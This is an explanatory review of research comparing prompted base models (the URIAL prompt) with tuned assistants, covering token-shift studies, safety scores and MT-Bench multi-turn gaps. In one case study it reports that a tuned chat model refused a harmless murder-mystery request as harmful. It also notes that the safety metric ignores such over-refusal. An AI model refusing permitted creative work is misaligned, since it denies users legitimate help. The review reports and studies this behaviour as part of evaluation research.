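# Where prompted base models fall short of tuned assistants: multi-turn conversation, constraints, mathematics and coding

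## What does it mean to prompt a base model into an assistant?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. A cheaper way is to leave the model unchanged and put a short text before the user's question, containing a few sample questions with good answers, so that the most likely continuation is another good answer. Researchers call this in-context alignment. The best-known prompt of this kind is URIAL, which is about a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

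Prompting a base model can work about as well as further training on a single question, but it tends to fall behind on the next one. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. With the URIAL prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B (v0.1), a small open model, averaged 7.49 on the opening questions, against 7.31 for the assistant its developer had trained from it. On the follow-ups, the prompted model averaged 5.86 and the trained one 6.39. The drop was larger for the base version of GPT-4, which averaged 7.96 with the prompt on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the GPT-4 assistant of March 2023 averaged 8.96 and 9.03.

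### Pretraining, tuning and prompting

During pretraining, a model works through text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, so that the token that came next would have been a little more probable. Meta pretrained Llama 2, the model used in much of this research, on 2 trillion tokens. The model acquires a good deal of knowledge in the process, since predicting the text of a chemistry textbook requires knowing some chemistry.

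Instruction fine-tuning comes next. It is the same kind of learning on much less text, consisting of instructions paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows. People compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred sort of answer more likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then tunes the assistant to score well with that model. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, put the data behind Llama 2's chat version at about 28,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.9 million items of preference data, based on Meta's description. The result of this training is a tuned assistant, called the official instruct model when the base model's own developer releases it.

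In-context learning does not change the model's weights. A user places a few worked examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. The behaviour disappears when the user removes the demonstrations.

The performance gap between a prompted base model and its tuned counterpart gives a rough estimate of what tuning added. A thousand tokens of prompt can teach a model very little about the world, so the competence a prompted base model shows must mostly have been in its weights since pretraining. This estimate is relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches the format of interaction.

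An early hint in that direction came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on only about 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 35.2% to 37.3%.

### What a base model does with a question

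A base model given a question with no surrounding prompt often doesn't answer it. According to Han, this is because the model has learned to continue web pages. A question on a web page may appear in a list of similar questions with no answers, so more questions are a reasonable continuation. Lin and colleagues list four failures: the model repeats the question, generates more questions, adds background to the question, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully.

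Zheng and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and told it to output only the answer. The model correctly said that the money supply increases, but it wrote a full sentence instead of giving a lettered option. They then asked how this affects the user's daily life, with three examples. The model repeated its first sentence and added a numbered list. The first item was increasing the money supply, the second was increasing the money supply and lowering the discount rate, and the third repeated the second with "increasing the money supply" added again. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 across all of MT-Bench.

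LLaMA-13B is an old model, and this kind of looping depends partly on how the software picks each token. To prevent it, Lin and colleagues ran their base models with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already used less likely to appear again. Zhao and colleagues found that a later base model with similar settings gives passable answers without any demonstrations.

### From retrieved examples to a fixed prompt

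Han's note of August 2023 was among the first attempts to get open-ended chat from an untuned base model. For each question, his program searched a pool of 9,716 prompts, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5, and retrieved those most similar to the question. About nine fitted into the 3,000 tokens he allowed. The program put the closest match last, just before the user's question, and introduced every answer with the same phrase. The model still sometimes went on to write a new question of its own after answering, so the program cut the text off there.

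Han tested this on 300 prompts (creative writing, open-ended questions, brainstorming), sampling five answers to each and having GPT-4 compare them with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 at 13 billion parameters won 11.4% of the comparisons with no demonstrations and 78.4% with retrieved ones, against 84.1% for Meta's tuned chat model of the same size. With demonstrations drawn at random from the pool, it won 62.9%, and Han concluded that demonstrations should match the question. However, the random demonstrations already produced about three quarters of the improvement, so the base model seems mainly to have lacked any indication that it was supposed to answer.

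His setup also did little to address longer conversations. He had replaced the pool's original answers with GPT-3.5's, partly to weaken the multi-turn patterns in the data, and he left multi-turn dialogue as an open question.

Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, uses the same three examples for every query instead of retrieving them. The researchers had compared base models with their tuned versions token by token and found that the two differed mostly in style, such as greetings, transitions and disclaimers. If tuning mainly teaches style, examples in that style might be enough, whatever their topic. A GPT model graded Llama-2-7B's responses on six qualities, and the responses averaged 4.33 out of 5 with URIAL and 3.72 with examples retrieved from a pool of 800,000. More than half of that difference comes from the safety grade, and URIAL's prompt includes an example of a refusal.

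### The parts of the URIAL prompt

URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". The prompt opens with a line that introduces what follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. This helps because the model is then continuing a recognisable type of document. One heading appears above every user query and another above every answer, so it is clear where each answer should begin.

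The rules come next, adapted by Lin and colleagues from the system prompt of Llama 2's chat version. The rules call for answers that are helpful, honest, well structured, detailed and engaging, forbid harmful or false content, and let the assistant decline controversial topics.

The rest is three demonstrations:

- **A request to refuse.** The user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer opens with sympathy, declines, suggests talking to someone trusted or going to the authorities, and closes with a warning about violence.
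- **A role-play question.** The user is a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer greets the user, lists six techniques, adds a reminder about the law and offers further help.
- **A factual question.** The user asks about common types of renewable energy. The answer greets the user, lists five with a few sentences on each, sums up and invites more questions.

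The second and third answers follow the same plan: a warm opening that responds to the question, a numbered list in which each item has a short title and then details, and a friendly close. Lin and colleagues took the plan from ChatGPT and similar assistants, which often answer in lists. The prompt therefore supplies the style of a tuned assistant, and the base model has to supply the content and imitate the style well enough to apply it to new answers. Because the prompt never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result for every user, which Han's method did not allow.

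However, "URIAL" refers to more than one prompt. The version that Zhao and colleagues print keeps the renewable-energy question but replaces the other two demonstrations with a worked arithmetic problem and instructions for deep-frying a turkey. Its rules mention mathematics and coding and leave out the safety clauses. Lin and colleagues tried a second set of three examples on Mistral-7B and got nearly the same average score (4.64 against 4.63), so the choice of examples may matter little on their benchmark. The rules seem to matter even less. Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of the three demonstrations on another release of Mistral-7B, with and without the rules, and the rules made no clear difference to the scores.

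### Adding a second turn

To continue a conversation, the program adds the user's first question and the model's answer to the prompt as a fourth demonstration, under the same headings as the others, and places the new question after it.

The format is awkward here because the three original demonstrations are unrelated. No answer in them depends on an earlier exchange, and nothing in the layout marks the fourth as the start of an ongoing conversation.

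Lin and colleagues argued that URIAL handles multi-turn conversation, and suggested that tuned assistants may owe their conversational ability largely to their base models. Their evidence was one case study, in which Llama-2-7B gives a decent recipe for a Bloody Mary. Asked to make the drink more special, the model's suggestions include a splash of hot sauce, although the recipe already has Tabasco. Asked later to name the drink, it offers ten names, one of which is "The Bloody Mary". Both follow-up answers begin with "Hello!", as the demonstrations do. The conversation is loosely coherent, but a grader could like each answer on its own and still mark the model down for ignoring what came before.

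### How MT-Bench works

MT-Bench tests whether a model can handle a follow-up request that depends on an earlier turn. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 two-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. In one writing item, the model must first write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. It fails if it writes another post that ignores this constraint. In one mathematics item, the model is given f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and must first find f(2), which is 0, and then find an x at which f(x) = 0. A model that uses its first answer can reply x = 2 without further calculation.

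GPT-4 then grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the MT-Bench score is the average grade. The first-turn score is the average for the 80 opening answers, and the second-turn score is the average for the 80 follow-ups. Grading by language model has since become common, and *FairJudge* (2026) counts MT-Bench among the frameworks that established the practice.

To test GPT-4 as a grader, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge pairs of answers as well. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted, all of these agreement rates fall between 59% and 67%. GPT-4 also has known weaknesses as a grader. When the researchers padded answers by restating a numbered list in other words, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-3.5. Even the lower rate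 could matter here because URIAL's demonstrations often use lists. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

In the Federal Reserve example, Vicuna-13B, which Zheng and colleagues had tuned from LLaMA-13B, answered the follow-up fluently but explained that bond purchases may push interest rates up, when they push them down. GPT-4 still judged the answer relevant and accurate.

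Tuned models also tend to do worse on follow-ups. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from the group behind MT-Bench, gives separate scores for each turn for 14 tuned models, and all but GPT-4 did worse on the second. Vicuna-7B, for example, fell from 6.69 to 5.30. Because a drop between turns is common, the useful measure for a prompted base model is how much further its score falls than that of the tuned assistant made from the same weights.

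## What can a three-example prompt reproduce?

On single questions, a prompt with three demonstrations and a few rules can reproduce most of what graders liked about the tuned assistants of 2023. Lin and colleagues found this by measuring how often tuning changes a model's next token, then testing whether URIAL, a prompt of this kind, could have the same effect as tuning.

### How often tuning changes the next token

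Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. About one token in thirteen fell outside the top three. That share was similarly low for Mistral-7B and its official instruct model, and for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a version tuned outside Meta.

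In one example, the user asks who created Superman, and the chat model names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, two American comic book "artists and writers". For the first of those two nouns, the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. "Artists" ranked third for the base model, which makes this a marginal position. The answer would have been just as good with the two words swapped.

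The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "sorry" and the "1" that opens a numbered list. They also clustered near the start of answers. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked on average among the base model's top five, and towards the end of an answer the base model gave it a probability close to 1. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that this happens because a longer context gradually compensates for the difference between the two models. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style, and that the base model already has the content but needs a suitable opening to produce it.

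However, these percentages probably understate the effect of tuning. The base model predicts each token after reading the tuned model's answer up to that point, so the tuned model has already settled whether to refuse, what to cover and in what order. Many tokens are also easy for any model to predict. For example, "Siegel" takes two tokens, and after "Sie" there is little choice about the next one. Lin and colleagues gave no baseline for how often two unrelated models would agree.

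A small number of changed tokens can also matter a great deal. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained for reasoning and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, close to Lin and colleagues' figures. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, shifted even fewer positions. Both kinds of training were effective, so a low share of shifted tokens doesn't show that tuning taught only style.

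A more direct test is to give a base model the stylistic words. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), a base model with 70 billion parameters responded to Lin and colleagues' instructions. Wherever its top choice had a low probability, a much smaller tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a single word. A few such words narrowed the base model's range of likely continuations to that of a tuned model. The small model is unlikely to have contributed much knowledge, so this supports the idea that tuning works partly by steering. But the experiment measured how concentrated the probabilities became, not how good the answers were.

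Zhao and colleagues found a difference between prompting and tuning that comparing only the models' top choices can miss. Using 25 questions with fixed answers, they measured how far each model's next-token probabilities departed from those of the unprompted base model, Mistral-7B-v0.2. With URIAL in the prompt, the difference was large for the first few tokens, then fell to about zero. Instruction fine-tuning on only three examples kept the model further from the base model for the rest of the answer, and fine-tuning on 4,000 moved it further still. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the prompt mostly affects how an answer starts, while tuning changes the model's predictions throughout.

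### Scores on single questions

For the second step, Lin and colleagues built just-eval-instruct, a test of 1,000 requests. Eight hundred are ordinary requests from existing collections, including 80 from MT-Bench, and 200 are harmful. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT graded the answers to the harmful requests on safety, using the same scale. The overall score is the average of the six grades, so safety makes up a sixth of it.

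The table gives four of the six grades and the overall score, as reported by Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Version | Helpfulness | Factuality | Engagement | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Base, no demonstrations | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | Base with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | Official chat model | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
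| Mistral-7B | Base with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Official instruct model | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | Base, no demonstrations | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | Base with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B | Official chat model | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The prompted version of Mistral-7B scored higher than the tuned version on all six grades, and the prompted Llama-2-70B scored higher on every grade except safety. The prompted Llama-2-7B did worse than its tuned version, but nearly all of that gap comes from safety. On the other five grades, the prompted version averaged 4.34 and the tuned version 4.36.

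Lin and colleagues also had annotators compare the prompted and tuned models' answers to 100 of the requests. The annotators called 71.1% of the Mistral-7B pairs and 75.1% of the Llama-2-70B pairs a tie. When they had a preference, they chose the prompted model about twice as often.

### What the graders reward

The grading instructions define clarity as good structure, depth as thoroughness, and engagement as a human-like tone. URIAL's demonstrations have all three qualities, so the model can copy much of what is graded from the prompt. Lin and colleagues also tried demonstrations with plain, unstyled answers. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18 with these and 4.33 with URIAL. Its factuality grade was also lower, at 3.56 against 4.16, although the weights were the same. Perhaps the styled prompt helped the model recall more facts, or perhaps GPT-4 graded well-presented answers as more accurate than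 they were.

One of Lin and colleagues' case studies suggests that GPT-4's grades are not very precise. A user asks for a creative twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B-chat refuses, calling the topic harmful, and suggests a scavenger hunt instead. The prompted base model offers ten twists, six of which differ only in whether the killer had been thought dead or taken for a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave this list 5 out of 5 on every quality, including depth. It gave the refusal 3 for factuality because it contained no relevant facts, but gave the list 5 for factuality while noting that it contained no facts either. The prompted answer is clearly more useful than the refusal, but a grader that gives this list full marks for depth will have trouble telling a good answer from an excellent one.

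Annotators approved 94.1% of the explanations that GPT-4 gave for its grades, and their own preferences between pairs of answers agreed with the automatic grades 87.8% of the time. But good models score close together near the top of the scale. The prompted Llama-2-70B got 4.74, and the GPT-4 assistant of March 2023 got 4.79. On MT-Bench's opening questions, which are graded out of 10, Zhao and colleagues report a wider gap, with 7.61 for the prompted Llama-2-70B and 8.96 for GPT-4. The near tie in the automatic grades is therefore weak evidence about whether prompting matches the best tuning.

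The evaluation could not detect some failures. None of its 1,000 requests has a follow-up, so it did not test Lin and colleagues' claim that URIAL handles conversations. GPT-4 graded without a reference answer, so it could have missed convincing mistakes. Lin and colleagues also noted that open models were weak in coding and mathematics, with or without tuning, and that these areas may still need tuning.

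Lin and colleagues compared only models from 2023, and later pairs look different. On MT-Bench's opening questions, Zhao and colleagues report 6.84 for Llama-3-8B with URIAL and 8.29 for its official instruct model. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored below a prompted base model in 2023, was a new company's early attempt at tuning, so it was fairly easy to beat.

Newer base models also make the comparison harder to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that the pretraining data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may include text written by other language models, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as a cleaner example. Lin, the first author of the URIAL paper, noticed apparent evidence of this in a public demo for chatting with base models, where the base version of Llama-3-8B often answers that OpenAI built it. If a base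 model was trained on many assistant conversations, a short prompt may only need to bring out what it learned from them.

### Refusing harmful requests

Half of the 200 harmful requests come from a red-teaming collection, which people wrote while trying to make a chatbot misbehave. The other half come from MaliciousInstruct, a set of openly malicious instructions. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means it promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions and 5 means it refuses or redirects the user. The safety score therefore measures whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, not whether it also refuses harmless ones, so the chat model that would not discuss a murder mystery still scored 5.00.

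Base models do very badly on this test without help. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 and Llama-2-70B 1.50, so the larger model's extra knowledge did not make it safer. Plain demonstrations raised Llama-2-7B only to 1.97, while URIAL, which includes the refusal about torturing a friend, raised it to 4.29. A longer prompt that Lin and colleagues tried, with eight demonstrations including another on safety, raised Llama-2-7B to 4.97, almost level with the chat model, but lowered its score on each of the other five qualities.

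The larger model, Llama-2-70B, needed fewer examples. It scored 4.88 with a single demonstration, the harmless question about renewable energy. That prompt includes rules about harmful content but no example of a refusal, so a 70-billion-parameter base model can apparently refuse harmful requests based on written rules alone.

The exact wording of the demonstration matters a lot for smaller models. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) kept URIAL's questions but replaced its answers with ones from GPT-4. They tested the Llama 2 base models on 100 of Lin and colleagues' harmful requests, using a newer model, GPT-4o, as the grader. The safety score fell from 4.97 to 3.50 for the 7B model and from 4.95 to 3.84 for the 13B model, but only from 5.00 to 4.92 for the 70B model.

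Huang and colleagues suspected that a single sentence was responsible for the loss. URIAL's answer to the torture question includes "However, I cannot assist with that request." GPT-4's answer is sympathetic and tells the user to talk things over calmly, but it never says that it won't help. When they added the sentence to GPT-4's answer, the 7B model's score rose from 3.50 to 3.88 and the 13B model's from 3.84 to 4.36. The 7B model's answers with the worst grade fell from 32 to 23 out of 100. So the sentence accounts for about a quarter of the loss in the 7B model and about half in the 13B model. Much of a small prompted model's safety seems to come from copying a form of words, and it is easy to lose by accident.

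### Which parts of the prompt do the work

Huang and colleagues also divided the URIAL prompt into its format (the Markdown symbols around each query and answer), its system prompt (the introduction and rules) and its three demonstrations. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on Llama 2 base models of three sizes. With each combination, the models answered 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests from just-eval-instruct, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

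Every prompt with demonstrations beat every prompt without them, regardless of model size. The lowest score with demonstrations was 4.19 (the 7B model), and the highest without them was 3.81 (the 70B model). The 70B model scored 2.12 overall with the bare question, 2.98 with the format alone, 3.81 with the format and rules, 4.73 with the demonstrations alone and 4.83 with the full prompt. The demonstrations alone therefore produced about 96% of the full prompt's improvement over the bare question.

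Demonstrations can't be fully separated from format, though, because the model has to be able to tell where the question ends and the answer begins. Even the version without Markdown kept the labels "Query:" and "Answer:". The result shows that three examples make the extra symbols and the rules largely unnecessary, which fits with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the rules made no clear difference on MT-Bench.

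Without demonstrations, the prompts were unreliable. With the rules but no Markdown symbols, the 70B model scored 1.74, lower than with no prompt. In 161 of 200 cases it wrote "Query:" again instead of answering, and the program cut off the text there, leaving an empty answer. The 7B and 13B models answered normally with the same prompt and scored 3.10 and 3.56.

When Huang and colleagues added the rules to a prompt that already had demonstrations, the 7B and 13B models became safer but less helpful. For example, the 7B model without Markdown rose from 4.17 to 5.00 on safety and fell from 4.36 to 4.25 on helpfulness. The 70B model did not show this tradeoff.

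Huang and colleagues' results also match Lin and colleagues' on the effect of model size. With the full prompt, every variant they tried on the 70B base model scored between 4.80 and 4.87, above the official chat model. At 7B and 13B, the chat versions scored higher. The 7B chat model, used without its system prompt, scored higher than any prompted 13B model.

### Does the answer have to match the question?

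If demonstrations mainly teach style, it should not matter much whether their answers are right. Min and colleagues (2022) found something similar for classification and multiple-choice tasks, where random labels in the demonstrations did little harm. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this holds for open-ended requests by scrambling the demonstrations in several ways and recording the first-turn MT-Bench score. They did this first with URIAL's three demonstrations and then with three more, found by searching for examples that raised the score.

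| Content of the demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each question with the next one's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
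| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three demonstrations, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored almost as well when it saw only the answers (6.94) as when it saw the full question-answer pairs (6.99). This is good evidence that the model picks up what an answer should look like and hardly needs to see which question each answer belongs to.

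Pairing questions with the wrong answers lowered the score a lot, however. With random answers from the same category (a coding question with the answer to a different coding question, for instance), the style was still suitable but the content was wrong, and the score fell to 6.24. Answers from other categories were wrong in style as well, and the score fell to 4.13, well below the 6.52 that the model got with no demonstrations. Such a prompt sets a pattern in which answers are unrelated to questions.

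With six demonstrations, correct question-answer pairs clearly outscored answers alone, by 0.41 points for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model may learn something from the relation between question and answer once it has enough examples. But Zhao and colleagues had picked the three extra demonstrations because they raised the score when used as correct pairs, so the comparison favours correct pairs.

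The prompt added only about half a point to Mistral-7B-v0.2's score in this experiment, because the base model already scored 6.52 without demonstrations. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to the tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, its first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58. It fell to 4.29 when the demonstrations included only the questions, because the model sometimes answered all the questions in the prompt.

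### Knowledge and tool use

Huang and colleagues found two tests on which prompted base models beat the official chat models. One was Natural Questions, which has 3,610 factual questions. At 70B, the base model answered 42.2% correctly when given only the question and 34.3% with URIAL, while the chat model answered 29.4% correctly. The order was the same at 7B (30.7%, 27.5% and 18.6%) and at 13B (36.3%, 30.2% and 21.8%). They took this to mean that aligning a model by either prompting or tuning reduces its ability to use its knowledge, and that prompting reduces it less.

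The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation. A response counted as correct if its first sentence contained the right answer. An unprompted base model tends to start with the answer, and any nonsense it writes afterwards does not affect its score. An assistant that starts with a greeting or background may give the answer too late for it to count.

Some of Huang and colleagues' results support this explanation. The 70B chat model's score fell from 29.4% to 18.0% when they gave it its usual system prompt, and the 7B base model's fell from 27.5% to 17.8% when they removed the Markdown symbols from the URIAL prompt. Neither change altered the weights, so neither can have removed any knowledge, yet each lowered the score by about ten points, as much as the gap between the base and chat models in some of the comparisons. At 70B, the models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves did about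 as well as the prompted base model, scoring 32.0% after training on a large set of GPT-4 answers and 34.0% after training on 1,000 human-written examples. The test therefore gives little reason to think that tuning erases facts, or that prompting preserves them better than supervised fine-tuning does in large models.

The other test was T-Eval, which breaks the use of external tools into six skills: following instructions, planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding and review. Huang and colleagues used only 100 samples. The 70B base model scored 57.9 with the prompt that had done best on just-eval-instruct and 46.9 with the standard URIAL prompt, compared with 41.3 for the chat model. With either prompt, the base model beat the chat model by a wide margin on retrieval and understanding. Its understanding scores were 42.7 and 31.2, compared with 11.7 for the chat model. The chat model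 was better at planning and review.

The smaller base models don't consistently beat the chat models. At 13B, the base model scored 45.5 with the standard prompt and 35.7 with the prompt that had done best on just-eval-instruct, while the chat model scored 39.8. At 7B, the base model scored slightly below the chat model with both prompts. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. On the instruction-following part, the 70B base model scored 42.2 with the standard prompt and 90.7 with the other, while the chat model scored 39.5. A base model prompted to use tools can therefore do well, but 100 samples and two prompts are too few to show how reliably.

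## How far do prompted base models fall behind in the second turn of a conversation?

On MT-Bench, prompted base models score on average about two points out of 10 lower than their tuned counterparts on the follow-up question, but less than one point lower on the opening question. Lin and colleagues had been more optimistic about multi-turn conversation, but they based their claim on a Bloody Mary chat with only four user messages, one of which is just a thank-you. They neither graded the chat nor compared it with a tuned model's.

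Zhao and colleagues compared nine prompted base models with their official tuned versions. They took seven of the nine prompted results from URIAL's public repository, so mistakes by outsiders rerunning URIAL can't explain the low scores for those seven models. The last row and the two "lead" columns are calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Prompted, first turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned lead, first turn | Prompted, second turn | Tuned, second turn | Tuned lead, second turn |
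|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 1.39 | 3.91 | 5.91 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | −0.24 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 1.45 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 1.25 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 3.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 1.32 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | −0.18 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 1.07 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 1.66 |
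| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 0.50 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 1.00 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 3.99 |
| Average | 7.29 | 8.13 | 0.84 | 5.46 | 7.50 | 2.04 |

In all nine pairs, the tuned model scored higher than the prompted base model in the second turn, and the difference between them moved in its favour from the first turn to the second. Between the turns, the prompted base models dropped 1.82 points on average and the tuned models dropped 0.63.

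### The largest gaps and the near-ties

Two of the strongest models have the largest gaps. With the prompt, Llama-3-70B fell from 7.71 on the first turn to 5.09 on the second, while its tuned version fell only from 8.96 to 8.51. GPT-4-Base dropped even more. Without these two pairs, the tuned models' average lead on follow-ups would be 1.56, still about twice their lead on opening questions.

These two base models probably had the knowledge to do better. On follow-ups, Llama-3-70B scored 1.5 points below Llama-2-70B, an older and generally weaker model. Zhao and colleagues' scores by subject, averaged over both turns, show GPT-4-Base at 5.93 on humanities questions with URIAL and Llama-2-7B at 8.08 with the same prompt. GPT-4-Base surely knows more history and economics than a 7-billion-parameter model, so it must have lost points for something else, perhaps for ignoring what the user had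 asked or for drifting into another kind of text. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues don't describe these answers. GPT-4 was also the grader and may have favoured the GPT-4 assistant, but that would not explain why it graded GPT-4-Base so differently on the two turns.

In two pairs, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the prompted and tuned models' averages over both turns differ by only 0.09 and 0.18, respectively. But in both pairs the prompted model scored slightly higher on the opening question and lower on the follow-up, which the averages don't show. Gaps of about half a point on 80 questions may be partly noise.

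Both of these models were in Lin and colleagues' original comparison, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but most of the other seven were not. With Mistral's next release, v0.2, the tuned model's follow-up score rose from 6.39 to 7.21 while the prompted base model's fell from 5.86 to 5.55, so the gap tripled, mostly because the tuned model improved.

### Llama 2 with other kinds of tuning

Huang and colleagues also ran MT-Bench on Llama 2 models of three sizes, including the two versions they had fine-tuned themselves, one on the 1,000 human-written examples (LIMA) and one on about 56,000 GPT-4 answers (Alpaca). All the scores they report are lower than those Zhao and colleagues report for Llama 2, so the useful comparisons are within the table.

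| Version | 7B, first turn | 7B, second turn | 13B, first turn | 13B, second turn | 70B, first turn | 70B, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 2.75 | 1.74 | 2.96 | 2.05 | 4.05 | 2.88 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.39 | 2.31 | 4.71 | 2.78 | 6.34 | 4.34 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 4.10 | 2.61 | 4.86 | 2.78 | 5.85 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 5.45 | 2.59 | 5.95 | 2.68 | 6.64 | 3.03 |
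| Official chat model | 6.54 | 4.88 | 6.71 | 5.05 | 6.65 | 5.98 |

At 70B, the prompted base model scored 0.31 points lower than the chat model on the opening question and 1.64 points lower on the follow-up. The pattern matches Zhao and colleagues' results, although the two 70B models are not nearly tied here.

It seems fair to call the prompted 70B base model and the 7B chat model tied, which is a poor result for a base model ten times the size. On follow-ups alone, the 70B model scored 4.91 with the best prompt Huang and colleagues had found for it, and the 7B chat model scored 4.88. Huang and colleagues stress that even the 7B chat model beat the prompted 70B model, which is true of the average over both turns. There the chat model got 5.71, and the 70B model got 5.34 with URIAL and 5.68 with the better prompt. But the chat model averaged only 4.99 with its usual system prompt.

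Fine-tuning does not by itself produce good follow-ups. At 70B, the model fine-tuned on Alpaca matched the chat model on the opening question (6.64 against 6.65) but scored about half as much on the follow-up (3.03 against 5.98). The prompted base model, with no fine-tuning, scored 4.34 on the follow-up. The Alpaca examples are single exchanges, so they did not train the model to continue a conversation.

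On follow-up questions, the LIMA model scored slightly higher than the Alpaca model at every size. The Alpaca models had higher averages only because they did better on the opening questions. Huang and colleagues concluded from those averages that the quantity of training data matters more than its quality for multi-turn dialogue, but their own results don't really support this.

Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 on up to 4,000 high-quality single-turn examples. Its follow-up score rose almost to the level of the official instruct model. The two studies used different data, base models and training methods, any of which could explain the difference.

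### Why the prompt might cause the problem

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second-turn gap appears because URIAL's demonstrations are all single exchanges, so the model has no follow-up to imitate. Adding follow-ups to the demonstrations closes part of the gap.

On opening questions, URIAL raised the scores of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B by about half a point or more. The benefit mostly disappeared in the second turn, where URIAL lowered Mistral's score from 5.68 to 5.55 and raised Llama's from 5.17 to 5.31.

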